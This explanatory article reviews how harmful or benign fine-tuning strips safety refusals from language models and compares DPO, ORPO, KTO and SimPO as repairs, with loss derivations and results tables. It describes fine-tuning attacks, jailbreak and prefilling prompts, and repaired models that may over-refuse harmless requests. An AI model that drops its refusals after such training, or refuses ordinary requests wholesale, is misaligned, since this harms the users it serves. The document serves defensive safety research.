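# Which preference optimization methods best restore safety after harmful fine-tuning

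## What does harmful fine-tuning do to a model, and what counts as restoring its safety?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Companies that offer these models as chat assistants also train them to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. Anyone who can train the model on new data can easily weaken these refusals, on purpose or by accident, and researchers have been looking for ways to restore them. One candidate is preference optimization, a group of methods that train a model to favour better answers over worse ones. The best-known are Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO).

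### How a chat model learns to refuse

A model is first pre-trained on general text, which gives it harmful knowledge along with everything else it learns. Developers filter the text, but much harmful material gets through, so the model has to learn to refuse in later training.

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with the answers they want, then adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make each token of the wanted answer more probable given the prompt and the preceding tokens. If some of the prompts are dangerous and the wanted answers are refusals, the model learns to refuse, including for requests outside the training set. A second step uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.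 Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this using a separate model that scores answers, while DPO learns from the pairs directly.

Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model behind most of the figures below, with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the supervised data combined helpful answers, safety examples and borderline cases, which were included to keep the model from refusing harmless requests. Meta then applied DPO to adversarial and borderline prompts. DPO therefore helped shape the refusals that someone may later want it to restore.

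The change to the model seems rather shallow. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe refusal as a routing process in which the middle layers represent a request as harmful and the last layers turn that representation into a refusal. After benign training had broken the refusals of a Llama 3.1 model, they could still detect a refusal signal, but a stronger signal towards compliance outweighed it. Copying the final layer's activations from the intact model restored 96.9% of the lost margin in favour of refusing. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because copying activations so close to the output would carry over most of the difference wherever it had arisen. The surviving refusal signal is better evidence that the training overrode the refusals without erasing them.

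### How further training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of data. A law firm might fine-tune a chat model on contracts, a retailer on its customer correspondence. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper: it freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Where the model would multiply its input by a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA puts

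W + (α/r) · BA

in its place. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, α is a fixed scaling number, and training changes only B and A. With r = 16, the value Zhang and colleagues chose, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 needs about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Afterwards one can add the correction into W, and the result has exactly the shape of the original model.

Harmful fine-tuning is further training on data that teach a safety-trained model to comply with dangerous requests. The first demonstrations date from 2023. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2. Fine-tuning on harmful data raised the share of test requests that received the most harmful grade of answer from 1.8% to 91.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 80.0% on Llama 2. Fine-tuning on benign data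 can also weaken safety unintentionally. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on a popular set of everyday instructions and answers raised its share from 5.5% to 31.8%.

Harmful fine-tuning also affects newer models. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 4% of harmful test prompts harmfully before fine-tuning, and 98% after training on 1,000 dialogue summaries that included 100 harmful samples. Its score at summarizing dialogues rose from 0.34 to 0.53, so a customer who tested only the summaries would have seen only an improvement.

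Guo and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on just 100 benign samples raised the rate from 6.2% to 75.4% on the same model. Extra safety training beforehand, on about 10,000 examples, lowered the starting rate to zero, but the same benign samples still raised it to 59.6%. With LoRA, the rate was only 2.4% after 100 samples but reached 44.8% after 5,000. LoRA doesn't protect against harmful data either, as Hu and colleagues used it and still measured a rate of 98%. General ability also fell, though less than safety. The fully fine-tuned model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, dropped from 68.6 to 55.0.

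Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and so can changing its system prompt or editing selected weights. When Gong, Ran and colleagues compared such methods, supervised fine-tuning did the most damage. The current figures come from small models, of roughly three to nine billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest models behave the same way.

### Who needs a repair, and what they have to work with

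A model is damaged if fine-tuning has weakened its refusals, whether the data were harmful or benign. Realignment means training or editing a damaged model so that it behaves safely again. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024, extended into 2026) describes four points at which developers can intervene, the last of which is realignment, after fine-tuning. Before that, they can clean the pre-training text, or harden the model during its original safety training so that later data shift it less. During fine-tuning, they can filter the data, limit how far the weights move, or mix in safe examples.

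Results from one stage do not carry over to another. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples into the harmful data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the harmfulness rate ended at 23.0% instead of 91.8%. This result is useful for prevention, but the model learned from both kinds of data at once, so the experiment did not test recovery after harmful training. GradShield filters training data, so it also does not help someone who already has a damaged model.

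Two kinds of people might want to realign a model, and their positions differ a good deal.

The first is a provider that sells fine-tuning as a service. Customers upload data, the provider trains its own model on it, and the customers use the result over the internet. Some customers may upload harmful samples deliberately, but Huang and colleagues think it is more common that they fail to notice them. The provider is well placed to repair the model because it has the original safe model, the customer's data and full control of the training. Huang and colleagues assume that it also keeps one set of dangerous questions with safe answers and another with harmful answers. If the result is bad, the provider can discard it and start again with cleaner data.

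Still, providers seldom realign a model after each fine-tuning job. The survey gives two reasons: repeating the safety training for every customer would cost too much, and it might spoil the customization the customer paid for. The cost objection is easier to dismiss, because it assumes a repair as large as the original safety training, whereas Zhang and colleagues attempted theirs with 950 samples or fewer.

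The other is a deployer, who takes a finished model from an untrusted source, such as a public platform where anyone can post one. Zhang and colleagues assume a deployer who knows neither the method nor the data used to alter the model, and so cannot filter the data or rerun the training. The deployer may not have the original model either. If the uploader names a public model as the starting point, the deployer can download it, but has to trust that the uploader named the right one.

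These differences determine which tools are available. Many of the repairs that Huang and colleagues list work on the weights directly. One of them, Safe LoRA, compares a safety-trained version of a model with a version without that training to find the directions in which safety training moved the weights, then projects the customer's update onto those directions, so it needs both versions. SFT and preference optimization need only the damaged model and a set of prompts with suitable answers. The original model would still help, because DPO and KTO measure how far the model moves from a frozen reference model. A provider can use the safe original as the reference, while a deployer without it has to use a frozen copy of the damaged model.

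When both the harmful fine-tuning and the repair use LoRA, the repair is added to weights that already contain the harmful update. Zhang and colleagues point out that this update stays frozen during the repair, so the repair counteracts it without removing it.

Huang and colleagues say defences built on preference data are under-explored. The main head-to-head test on damaged models, by Zhang and colleagues, covers DPO and ORPO but not KTO.

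### How to tell whether a repair has worked

The commonest measure is the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = harmful answers ÷ harmful test prompts

The name comes from security research, but authors also use it when they simply ask the model dangerous questions, without any attack. Zhang and colleagues call their version the unsafety score, which is the share of 1,900 unsafe questions that get an answer judged unsafe. The questions come from four public test sets.

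Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers usually have another language model, the judge, label them. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, and had it score the answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. Zhang and colleagues took the majority verdict of three judges: two Llama Guard models, which Meta built to classify unsafe content, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. On a sample of 200 answers, human labels agreed with the verdict a respectable 84% of the time. However, half the sample came from an undamaged model and half from a damaged one, so the check doesn't show how accurately the judges label a *repaired* model's answers. A gap of a few points between two repair methods therefore deserves little weight.

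Some studies use no judge model and instead search each answer for stock refusal phrases. They count any answer without such a phrase as harmful, even if it is gibberish. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) applied three ways of judging to the same attacks on the same three models. Phrase matching gave an average attack success rate of 68.3%, compared with 20.0% for a trained classifier and 26.8% for a language model with detailed scoring instructions. Part of the difference arose because the procedures also differed in how they chose among several answers to the same request.

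*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing such rates. The rates must stand for the same underlying quantity, and each must measure it accurately. Different test prompts or counting rules can break the first condition. For example, a model that gives a harmful answer on 5% of tries scores 5% if each prompt gets one try, but about 40% if each prompt gets ten independent tries and a single harmful answer counts as a success. A judge that is poor at identifying harmful answers breaks the second condition.

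Undamaged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 4% with Hu and colleagues, 6.2% with Guo and colleagues, and 35% with Zhang and colleagues because the questions and judging differ. A repair that ends at 10% in one paper may therefore be worse than one that ends at 30% in another. Scores are reliably comparable only within a single experiment, where the natural target is the original model's score, not zero. On the test by Zhang and colleagues, that target is 2% for Google's Gemma 2 and 53% for a model from the French company Mistral, which was not very safe to begin with.

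A low ASR alone is weak evidence that a model has been restored, because a model that refused every request would score zero. The first thing to check alongside it is utility, meaning performance on ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues average scores on four general benchmarks: MMLU, grade-school mathematics, reading comprehension and physical common sense. These scores can fall because of formatting errors. After one round of harmful training, more than a fifth of Llama 3.1's answers on the reading test were in the wrong format, and they lost points even if the model had understood the text. A provider's customer cares most about the task they had the model trained for, which general benchmarks don't measure, so that task needs a separate test.

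Over-refusal, or turning down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, also needs its own measure. A model can constantly refuse questions such as how to kill a process on a computer without losing its mathematical ability. Chouldechova and colleagues note that critics increasingly question whether safety should be equated with refusal.

Two further measures of a repair are its resistance to adversarial prompts and its durability. Adversarial prompts are written specifically to get around refusals. In a prefilling attack, for instance, the model must continue an answer that already begins in a compliant way. Zhang and colleagues tested only plain questions, so their scores don't measure resistance to such attacks. Durability is how much of the restored safety remains after someone fine-tunes the model again. This is a routine concern for providers, since a customer may return with more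 data.

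## How do DPO, ORPO, KTO and SimPO change a damaged model?

Each of these methods adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number calculated from the probabilities the model gives to example answers. DPO and KTO compare these probabilities with those of a frozen reference model. If the reference is a copy of the damaged model, the loss can fall a long way while the harmful answer is still more probable than the safe one. ORPO and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) have no reference model, so they avoid this problem, but they also have nothing to keep the model near its starting point.

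### Two answers from a damaged model

A model gives every possible answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are tiny, so the formulas use their natural logarithms, and differences between log-probabilities are measured in nats. An answer is about 2.7 times as probable as another if it leads by 1 nat, and about 22,000 times as probable if it leads by 10.

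In the formulas below, w is the chosen answer to a prompt and l is the rejected one. π(w) and π(l) are their probabilities under the model being trained, and ref(w) and ref(l) are their probabilities under the reference model. |w| is the number of tokens in w. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

This section uses one invented example for all four methods, in which someone asks a damaged model a dangerous question. The model assigns a log-probability of −40 to a 25-token refusal and −10 to a 28-token harmful answer, so the harmful answer leads by 30 nats. The original safe model assigned −8 to the refusal and −60 to the harmful answer, so the refusal led by 52 nats. These are only two of many possible answers, so the gap between them doesn't directly give the rate at which the model complies.

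Plain supervised fine-tuning uses only the refusal and ignores the harmful answer. Its loss, −log π(w), starts at 40, or 1.6 per token. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) showed in *ORPO* why ignoring the other answer can be a weakness. They trained a small language model on only the chosen answers from a public preference set, and the rejected answers became more probable too. Their model was not damaged, and a refusal has less in common with a harmful answer than two ordinary chat replies have with each other, so the effect may be smaller when repairing a damaged model.

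### DPO: progress relative to a reference

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, a reward model gives each answer y a score r(y), and training looks for the model that maximizes

average r(y) − β · KL(π, ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/ref(y)) over the model's own answers. It measures how far the model has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

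π*(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The best model takes the reference's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Z makes the results add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But one can rearrange the equation to express the reward in terms of the model:

r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/ref(y)) + β · log Z

The last step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, in which a person prefers w to l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)). Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Training then makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which gives the DPO loss:

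L = −log σ( β · [log(π(w)/ref(w)) − log(π(l)/ref(l))] )

DPO does not use a reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO still limits how far the trained model moves from the reference model, but only implicitly, through the reference model's presence in the loss.

A rearrangement makes the consequences for a repair easier to see. Call log π(w) − log π(l) the model's gap, and log ref(w) − log ref(l) the reference's gap. Then

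L = −log σ( β · [model's gap − reference's gap] )

For each pair, then, the reference contributes a single fixed number. The gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is

∇L = −β · σ( β · [reference's gap − model's gap] ) · [∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)]

Training steps in the opposite direction, so it raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The σ factor is a weight that is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair much worse than the reference does, 0.5 when both have the same log-probability gap between the answers, and close to 0 when the model ranks the pair much better. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall while both answers lose probability, a problem called likelihood displacement.

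In the example, suppose the reference is a copy of the damaged model and β is 0.1, a common setting. At the start both gaps are −30, so the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. If training then raises the refusal from −40 to −30 and lowers the harmful answer from −10 to −20, the model's gap improves by 20 nats. The loss falls to −log σ(2) = 0.127 and the weight to 0.12. Most of the loss is gone, but the harmful answer's log-probability is still 10 nats higher than the refusal's. By the time the two answers are equally likely, after a gain of 30 nats, the weight is about 0.05, a tenth of its starting value.

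The situation in the example is common even in healthy models. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) examined the pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by DPO's own measure. In almost half of them, the chosen answer still had a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one. That model had ordinary helpfulness training, where leaving a slightly worse answer more likely does little harm.

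Now suppose the reference is the original safe model. Its gap is +52 and the damaged model's is −30, a shortfall of 82 nats. The loss starts at about 8.2 and the weight is almost exactly 1. The weight is still 0.99 when the two answers are equally likely, and it falls to 0.5 only once the refusal leads by 52 nats again. The update for this pair has the same direction as before, but its weight stays high for much longer.

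### ORPO: imitation with a penalty

ORPO has no reference model. It adds a preference penalty to supervised training, so one run does both jobs. Hong and colleagues defined it through the average probability per token,

p(y) = exp( log π(y) / |y| )

and the odds that correspond to it, odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y)). The loss is

L = −log p(w) + λ · [ −log σ( log( odds(w) / odds(l) ) ) ]

The first term is the supervised loss on the chosen answer. The second, weighted by λ, shrinks as the odds of the chosen answer rise relative to those of the rejected one.

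In the example, the average token probabilities are about 0.2 for the refusal and 0.7 for the harmful answer. Their odds are 0.25 and 2.33, the ratio is 0.107 and its logarithm is −2.23. The penalty is therefore about 2.34, and the supervised loss is 1.61. Hong and colleagues weighted the penalty by a λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. With λ = 0.1, the whole loss is 1.84, and the supervised part makes up 87% of it. Zhang and colleagues print the penalty formula without the inner logarithm, which would give 0.64, but they trained with a standard software library, so this is probably a misprint.

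The gradient of the penalty, before λ, is

−δ · [ ∇log p(w) / (1 − p(w)) − ∇log p(l) / (1 − p(l)) ], where δ = 1 / (1 + odds(w)/odds(l))

Hong and colleagues print this gradient with the opposite sign because their derivation omits a minus. The factor δ works much like DPO's weight, except that it depends only on the model being trained. It is 0.90 at the start of the example and falls to 0.5 when the two answers have equal token probabilities. The factor 1/(1 − p) is larger for probable answers, although Hong and colleagues describe it as strengthening the gradient for improbable ones. It is 1.25 for the refusal and 3.33 for the harmful answer, so the penalty pushes the harmful answer down 2.7 times as strongly as it pulls the refusal up.

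That property is useful in a repair, but a small λ hides most of it. With λ = 0.1, and counting the supervised term, the upward push on the refusal is 1.11 and the downward push on the harmful answer is only 0.30, so ORPO mostly trains the model to imitate refusals. Hong and colleagues saw the same pattern in ordinary preference training of a Mistral model, where at λ = 0.1 the chosen answers gained probability but the rejected ones did not lose any. At 0.5 the chosen answers rose and the rejected ones fell, and at 1.0 both fell while the gap between them widened.

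ORPO also depends more than DPO on what the chosen answers contain, because its supervised term trains the model to reproduce them, while DPO uses only the comparison between chosen and rejected answers. According to Zhang and colleagues, public preference sets for safety ensure only that the chosen answer is more benign than the rejected one. The text ORPO trains the model to reproduce may therefore be a clear refusal or a hedged, slightly less harmful reply.

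### SimPO: average probabilities and a fixed margin

SimPO drops both the reference model and the supervised term. Meng and colleagues compare average log-probabilities per token and require the chosen answer to lead by a margin γ:

L = −log σ( (β/|w|) · log π(w) − (β/|l|) · log π(l) − γ )

Dividing by length is essential. Every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability, so without a reference model to offset this, long answers score lower simply because they are long. This distortion would be severe in a repair, because refusals are often short and harmful answers long. If a harmful answer has 400 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, its total log-probability is about −42, slightly below the −40 of the 25-token refusal in the example. A loss based on totals would already rank the refusal higher, although the model is far more confident of each token in the harmful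 answer. When Meng and colleagues removed the length division in ordinary training, their model produced long, repetitive text.

With β = 2 and γ = 1, the values they used for the base version of Llama 3, the example gives

2 · log 0.2 − 2 · log 0.7 − 1 = −3.51

and a loss of about 3.54. (SimPO's β looks much larger than DPO's only because it multiplies a per-token average. For a 25-token answer, DPO's 0.1 corresponds to 2.5.) The gradient's weight is σ(3.51) = 0.97 at the start. When the two token probabilities are equal it is still 0.73, and it reaches 0.5 only when the refusal's token probability is about 1.65 times that of the harmful answer. The margin does a similar job to the reference's gap in DPO, but it is the same for every pair, and the person running the training chooses it. A damaged starting model therefore can't lower the target.

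A model trained without a reference model can drift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, warns that such a model has more freedom to collapse, and that SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with proper tuning, but accept that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still produce degenerate text. They attribute the stability to a small learning rate (the size of each training step), preference data that cover many kinds of task, and the general robustness of large models.

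A typical repair lacks the second of those conditions. Zhang and colleagues' realignment sets contain 50 examples from each of 10 or 19 categories of unsafe request, but no ordinary tasks to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. The same concern applies to ORPO, though its supervised term trains the model to keep assigning a high probability to fluent answers, which gives some protection against degenerate text.

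### KTO: single answers and a moving baseline

KTO needs only single answers, each labeled desirable or undesirable, while the other three methods need pairs of answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before.

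For an answer y, let r = log(π(y)/ref(y)), the change in its log-probability since the reference. The loss is

- λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β · (r − z₀) ) ] for a desirable answer
- λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β · (z₀ − r) ) ] for an undesirable answer

The value function consists of the σ terms multiplied by λ_D or λ_U, which set how much each kind of answer counts. It is S-shaped, so it flattens for large gains and losses. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the model from the reference model, which measures how much the model has changed overall.

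Computing z₀ exactly would require generating many new answers, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching each prompt in a batch with the answer to another prompt, averaging r over these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. Training does not adjust the model to change z₀, so z₀ only affects how soon an example loses influence. A higher z₀ keeps desirable answers influential for longer once the model has begun to favour them. This could matter in a repair if most of the training answers are similar refusals. A refusal borrowed from another dangerous prompt still fits, so z₀ would rise as the model improves, and training would continue making the refusals more likely.

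Leaving out the constants β and λ, the size of KTO's gradient depends on

σ(β(r − z₀)) · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

This weight peaks at 0.25 when r equals z₀ and shrinks towards zero on either side. KTO therefore largely ignores both answers that the model has already learned and answers that it gets badly wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage because an answer that looks hopelessly wrong may be mislabelled. They also acknowledge that KTO may fail to learn from difficult examples with correct labels.

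For a damaged model, this almost reverses the effect that the choice of reference has in DPO. With β = 0.1 again and z₀ = 0 for simplicity, both answers start at r = 0 and have the maximum weight of 0.25 if the reference is the damaged model. If the reference is the original safe model, the refusal starts at r = −32 and the harmful answer at r = +50, so their weights are only 0.038 and 0.007. KTO therefore barely updates the model when it uses the safe reference, which gives DPO its strongest updates. Lowering β to 0.01 mostly solves this by raising the weights to 0.24 and 0.23. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a lower β and more passes through the data as the general remedy when KTO learns too little.

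The table compares the weights at the start of the example and at the point where the two answers become equally likely. For DPO and KTO, equally likely means that each answer has a log-probability of −25. For ORPO and SimPO, it means that the answers have equal token probabilities. The methods multiply their weights by different constants, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Reference | Weight at the start | Weight when level |
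|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | damaged model | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| DPO | original model | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ORPO (penalty only) | none | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| SimPO | none | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| KTO (refusal) | damaged model | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| KTO (refusal) | original model | 0.04 | 0.13 |

With the damaged model as reference, KTO keeps 60% of its initial weight when the two answers become equally likely, while DPO keeps only about 10%. KTO scores each answer separately, so in this example each has moved only 15 nats, whereas DPO uses the combined gain of 30. This doesn't mean that KTO repairs models better, since the learning rate and the data also affect the result. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs a learning rate two to ten times as high as DPO's.

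### What data and memory each method needs

A deployer can easily produce rejected answers by asking the damaged model dangerous questions and keeping the harmful replies. Safe answers are harder to get from the same model. Meng and colleagues, for instance, built some of their pairs by having a model answer each prompt five times and taking the best and worst replies. A badly damaged model might comply all five times, and then even the best reply would be harmful. The deployer would then have to get refusals from another model, human writers or a public data set.

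KTO is convenient when the data is unpaired, such as a log of harmful answers that users have reported, with no safe version of each. Paired data also works if each pair is split into a desirable and an undesirable example. If the two groups differ in size, their weights, λ_D and λ_U, can correct the balance. With one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues would set λ_D between 10 and 15 and leave λ_U at 1. They base that advice on tests of general ability, and they suggest that tasks such as preventing toxic output may need more weight on the undesirable side. Repairing a damaged model is probably closer to those tasks.

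ORPO and SimPO use less memory than DPO, but the saving can be modest. Standard DPO keeps both the model being trained and a fixed reference model loaded and runs each on both answers, which takes four passes per pair, whereas ORPO and SimPO need two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the memory saving at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. In a full training run of an eight-billion-parameter model, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO used about 10% less peak memory and 20% less running time than standard DPO. They add that DPO could match SimPO's memory use by running the reference model separately. The reference model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers never change, so one can compute and store them once, then unload the model.

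With LoRA, using the damaged model as the reference takes even less memory, because switching off the repair's added weights gives the reference without a second copy. A provider that has kept the customer's LoRA weights separate could switch off both sets to get the original model, also without a second copy. KTO needs an extra pass to estimate z₀, but it handles one answer at a time instead of two. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried a version with no reference model, which used less memory than the other methods but did worse than standard KTO on general tasks.

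### Which model should be the reference?

The original safe model is the natural reference for DPO on dangerous prompts, because it sets a target that the damaged model has yet to reach. Using the damaged model as the reference slows the repair but does not prevent it. If every label favours the refusal, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the refusal and the harmful answer widens, so enough training would eventually make the refusal more likely. In practice, training stops after a few passes over the data, and by then the weight DPO gives each example may be too small for the model to reach that point.

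Disagreement among the labels turns the delay into a fixed limit. Ethayarajh and colleagues worked out what DPO converges to when a share p of the labels for a prompt prefers one answer and the rest prefer the other. In terms of gaps, the result is

final gap = reference's gap + (1/β) · log( p / (1 − p) )

Suppose the refusal is the preferred answer in 90% of the example's labels and β is 0.1. The second term is then 22 nats. With the damaged model as the reference, the final gap is −8, so the harmful answer remains more likely than the refusal however long training lasts. The refusal becomes more likely only if it is preferred in more than about 95% of the labels. With the original model as the reference, the final gap is +74. Lowering β to 0.05 also helps, giving a final gap of +14 even with the damaged reference.

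Contradictory labels for exactly the same pair are rare in small repair sets, but Ethayarajh and colleagues think most public preference data contain some noise and contradiction. Inconsistent labels on similar prompts could also have much the same effect. They prove that under the same conditions KTO, with equal weights on desirable and undesirable answers, always moves towards the majority's choice. This comparison makes KTO look slightly better than it is, because DPO's first steps from a damaged reference also go in the right direction. Unlike KTO, though, DPO has a stopping point, which may come too early.

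By the same formula, using the original model as the reference can undo part of a customer's customization, even when most of the labels support it. Suppose a customer has trained the model to write summaries in a house style, and it now prefers that style to a generic summary by 40 nats, while the original model prefers it by only 2. If the repair data include such pairs, and 90% of the labels favour the house style, the final gap is 2 + 22 = 24 nats. With the customized model as the reference, the gap would be 40 + 22 = 62 nats, but that reference would also preserve the damaged model's tendency to comply with harmful requests.

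If the repair data contain only dangerous prompts, neither reference directly protects the customer's task, because DPO evaluates the reference only on the answers in its training pairs. The damaged reference may still help indirectly, because the weights on the training pairs shrink sooner and training changes the model less. Zhang and colleagues used the starting model as the DPO reference for a related reason. They wanted to preserve utility by keeping the repaired model's output close to the starting model's.

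A provider could use both models as references, the original for dangerous prompts and the customized one for ordinary tasks. The reference supplies one number per preference pair, so that number can come from a different model depending on the prompt. The combination is still a valid reference model that behaves differently on different prompts, so the derivation of DPO holds. Zhang and colleagues did not test this approach.

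A deployer who can't get the original model is left with three options. The first is to use the damaged model as the reference, with a low β. The second is to run a round of supervised training on refusals before DPO and use the resulting model as the reference. This adapts a suggestion from Rafailov and colleagues for a milder version of the problem, since public preference data often come from a model that is no longer available. They advise first training a model on the chosen answers and using that as the reference. If the supervised round brought the log-probability of the refusal to −15 and that of the harmful answer to −20, the reference would already favour the refusal by 5 nats, and DPO would only have to increase that margin. The third option is to use ORPO or SimPO, with some ordinary tasks in the training data to limit drift.

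In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues always started DPO from a damaged model and used that same model as the reference, which is the less demanding of the two options. Their scores therefore don't show how much more safety DPO would have restored with the original model as the reference.

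## Which method restored the most safety when they were compared directly?

DPO restored the most safety on average, but inconsistently. In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues damaged Llama 3.1 in six ways and tried six repairs on each damaged version. DPO removed nearly all the unsafe answers from four of the versions and had no effect on the other two. ORPO's best results were much weaker than DPO's, but it brought all six versions to within seven points of the original model's score.

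### How the experiment worked

The study appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026. Zhang and colleagues damaged the safety of four chat models, then tried to restore it in two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

The harmful fine-tuning used a set of 390 dangerous questions in 13 categories, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. ChatGPT gave the harmful answers in response to jailbreak prompts (adversarial prompts that get a model to drop its refusals) and the refusals when asked the questions plainly. The repair used 950 preference pairs from safe-rlhf, a public data set that covers 19 categories of harm.

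Four of the six training methods are SFT with different small trainable add-ons. LoRA is the standard one. QLoRA applies LoRA to a copy of the model compressed to four bits per weight, AdaLoRA gives more trainable parameters to the weight matrices that matter most, and IA3 trains only a few vectors that rescale signals inside the model. The other two methods, DPO and ORPO, also trained LoRA weights here, with the same rank of 16, so "LoRA" in the tables below means SFT with LoRA.

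Zhang and colleagues applied every repair to every damaged version of each model, giving 36 combinations per model. They removed test questions that closely resembled the training data. About a quarter of the remaining 1,900 questions concern hate speech, and 255 are requests for legal, financial or health advice.

The paper gives two different rules for combining the votes of its three judge models. The main text uses a majority vote, but the appendix counts an answer as unsafe only if "more than two" judges label it unsafe, which would require all three. Requiring unanimity would lower every score, though it probably wouldn't change the ranking much.

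### Llama 3.1: all or nothing with DPO

The original Llama 3.1 had an unsafety score of 35%, so that is the target for a repair. The table gives each damaged version's score, in percent, before and after each repair. Zhang and colleagues report each repair's effect as a rounded change in the score, so the scores after repair may be off by a point.

| Damaged with | Before repair | LoRA | QLoRA | AdaLoRA | IA3 | DPO | ORPO |
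|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 74 | 43 | 44 | 44 | 55 | 74 | 42 |
| QLoRA | 68 | 42 | 44 | 42 | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| AdaLoRA | 76 | 41 | 46 | 42 | 46 | 0 | 41 |
| IA3 | 52 | 43 | 42 | 45 | 48 | 0 | 37 |
| DPO | 41 | 46 | 48 | 46 | 47 | 4 | 39 |
| ORPO | 76 | 42 | 43 | 44 | 49 | 0 | 38 |

DPO lowered the score by an average of 40 points across the six versions, compared with 25 for ORPO and 22 for SFT with LoRA. DPO's average is misleading because its final scores were all either at most 4% or at least 70%.

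ORPO was far steadier, undoing between 83% and 93% of the increase in unsafe answers in the five versions with substantial damage. It did at least as well as every kind of SFT in every row, though its lead over SFT with LoRA was at most seven points and often only one or two. With 1,900 questions, chance can shift a score near 40% by about two points, so the consistency of ORPO's lead is stronger evidence than its size.

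When DPO succeeded, it made the models much more cautious than the original Llama 3.1. Three versions each gave unsafe answers to at most nine of the 1,900 questions, compared with about 667 for the original model. They lost only eight to ten points on the general benchmarks, so they could still write coherent answers, but they may have been refusing a lot of harmless requests too. XSTest, one of the four sources of test questions, is designed to detect over-refusal, yet Zhang and colleagues report only how the models handled unsafe questions.

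### Why did DPO fail after LoRA and QLoRA damage?

Zhang and colleagues note this exception but do not explain it. The amount of damage can't be the reason, because the versions damaged with AdaLoRA and ORPO started with slightly higher unsafety scores and DPO reduced both to zero.

Damage with LoRA and QLoRA also lowered Llama's average on the general benchmarks, by nine and eight points, while the other four ways of damaging it moved that average by about one point or less. This suggests that LoRA and QLoRA changed the model more deeply, in a way that the unsafety score doesn't capture. The score records whether the model gives a harmful answer, but not how much more probable that answer is than a refusal. Two models could both score 74% even if the gap in log-probability were 5 nats for one and 50 for the other.

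That difference would matter a lot for DPO, because its gradient on each pair shrinks early when the damaged model is the reference. A model with a small gap would come to prefer refusing, and that preference would keep growing. A model with a large gap would still prefer the harmful answer when most of the gradient was gone, so its unsafety score would hardly move. This would produce the all-or-nothing pattern in the table. DPO did change the version damaged with LoRA, lowering its benchmark average by another 12 points, but did not make it any safer.

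This is only a hypothesis, but it would be easy to test by measuring the gaps in each damaged version or by repeating the repair with the original model as the reference.

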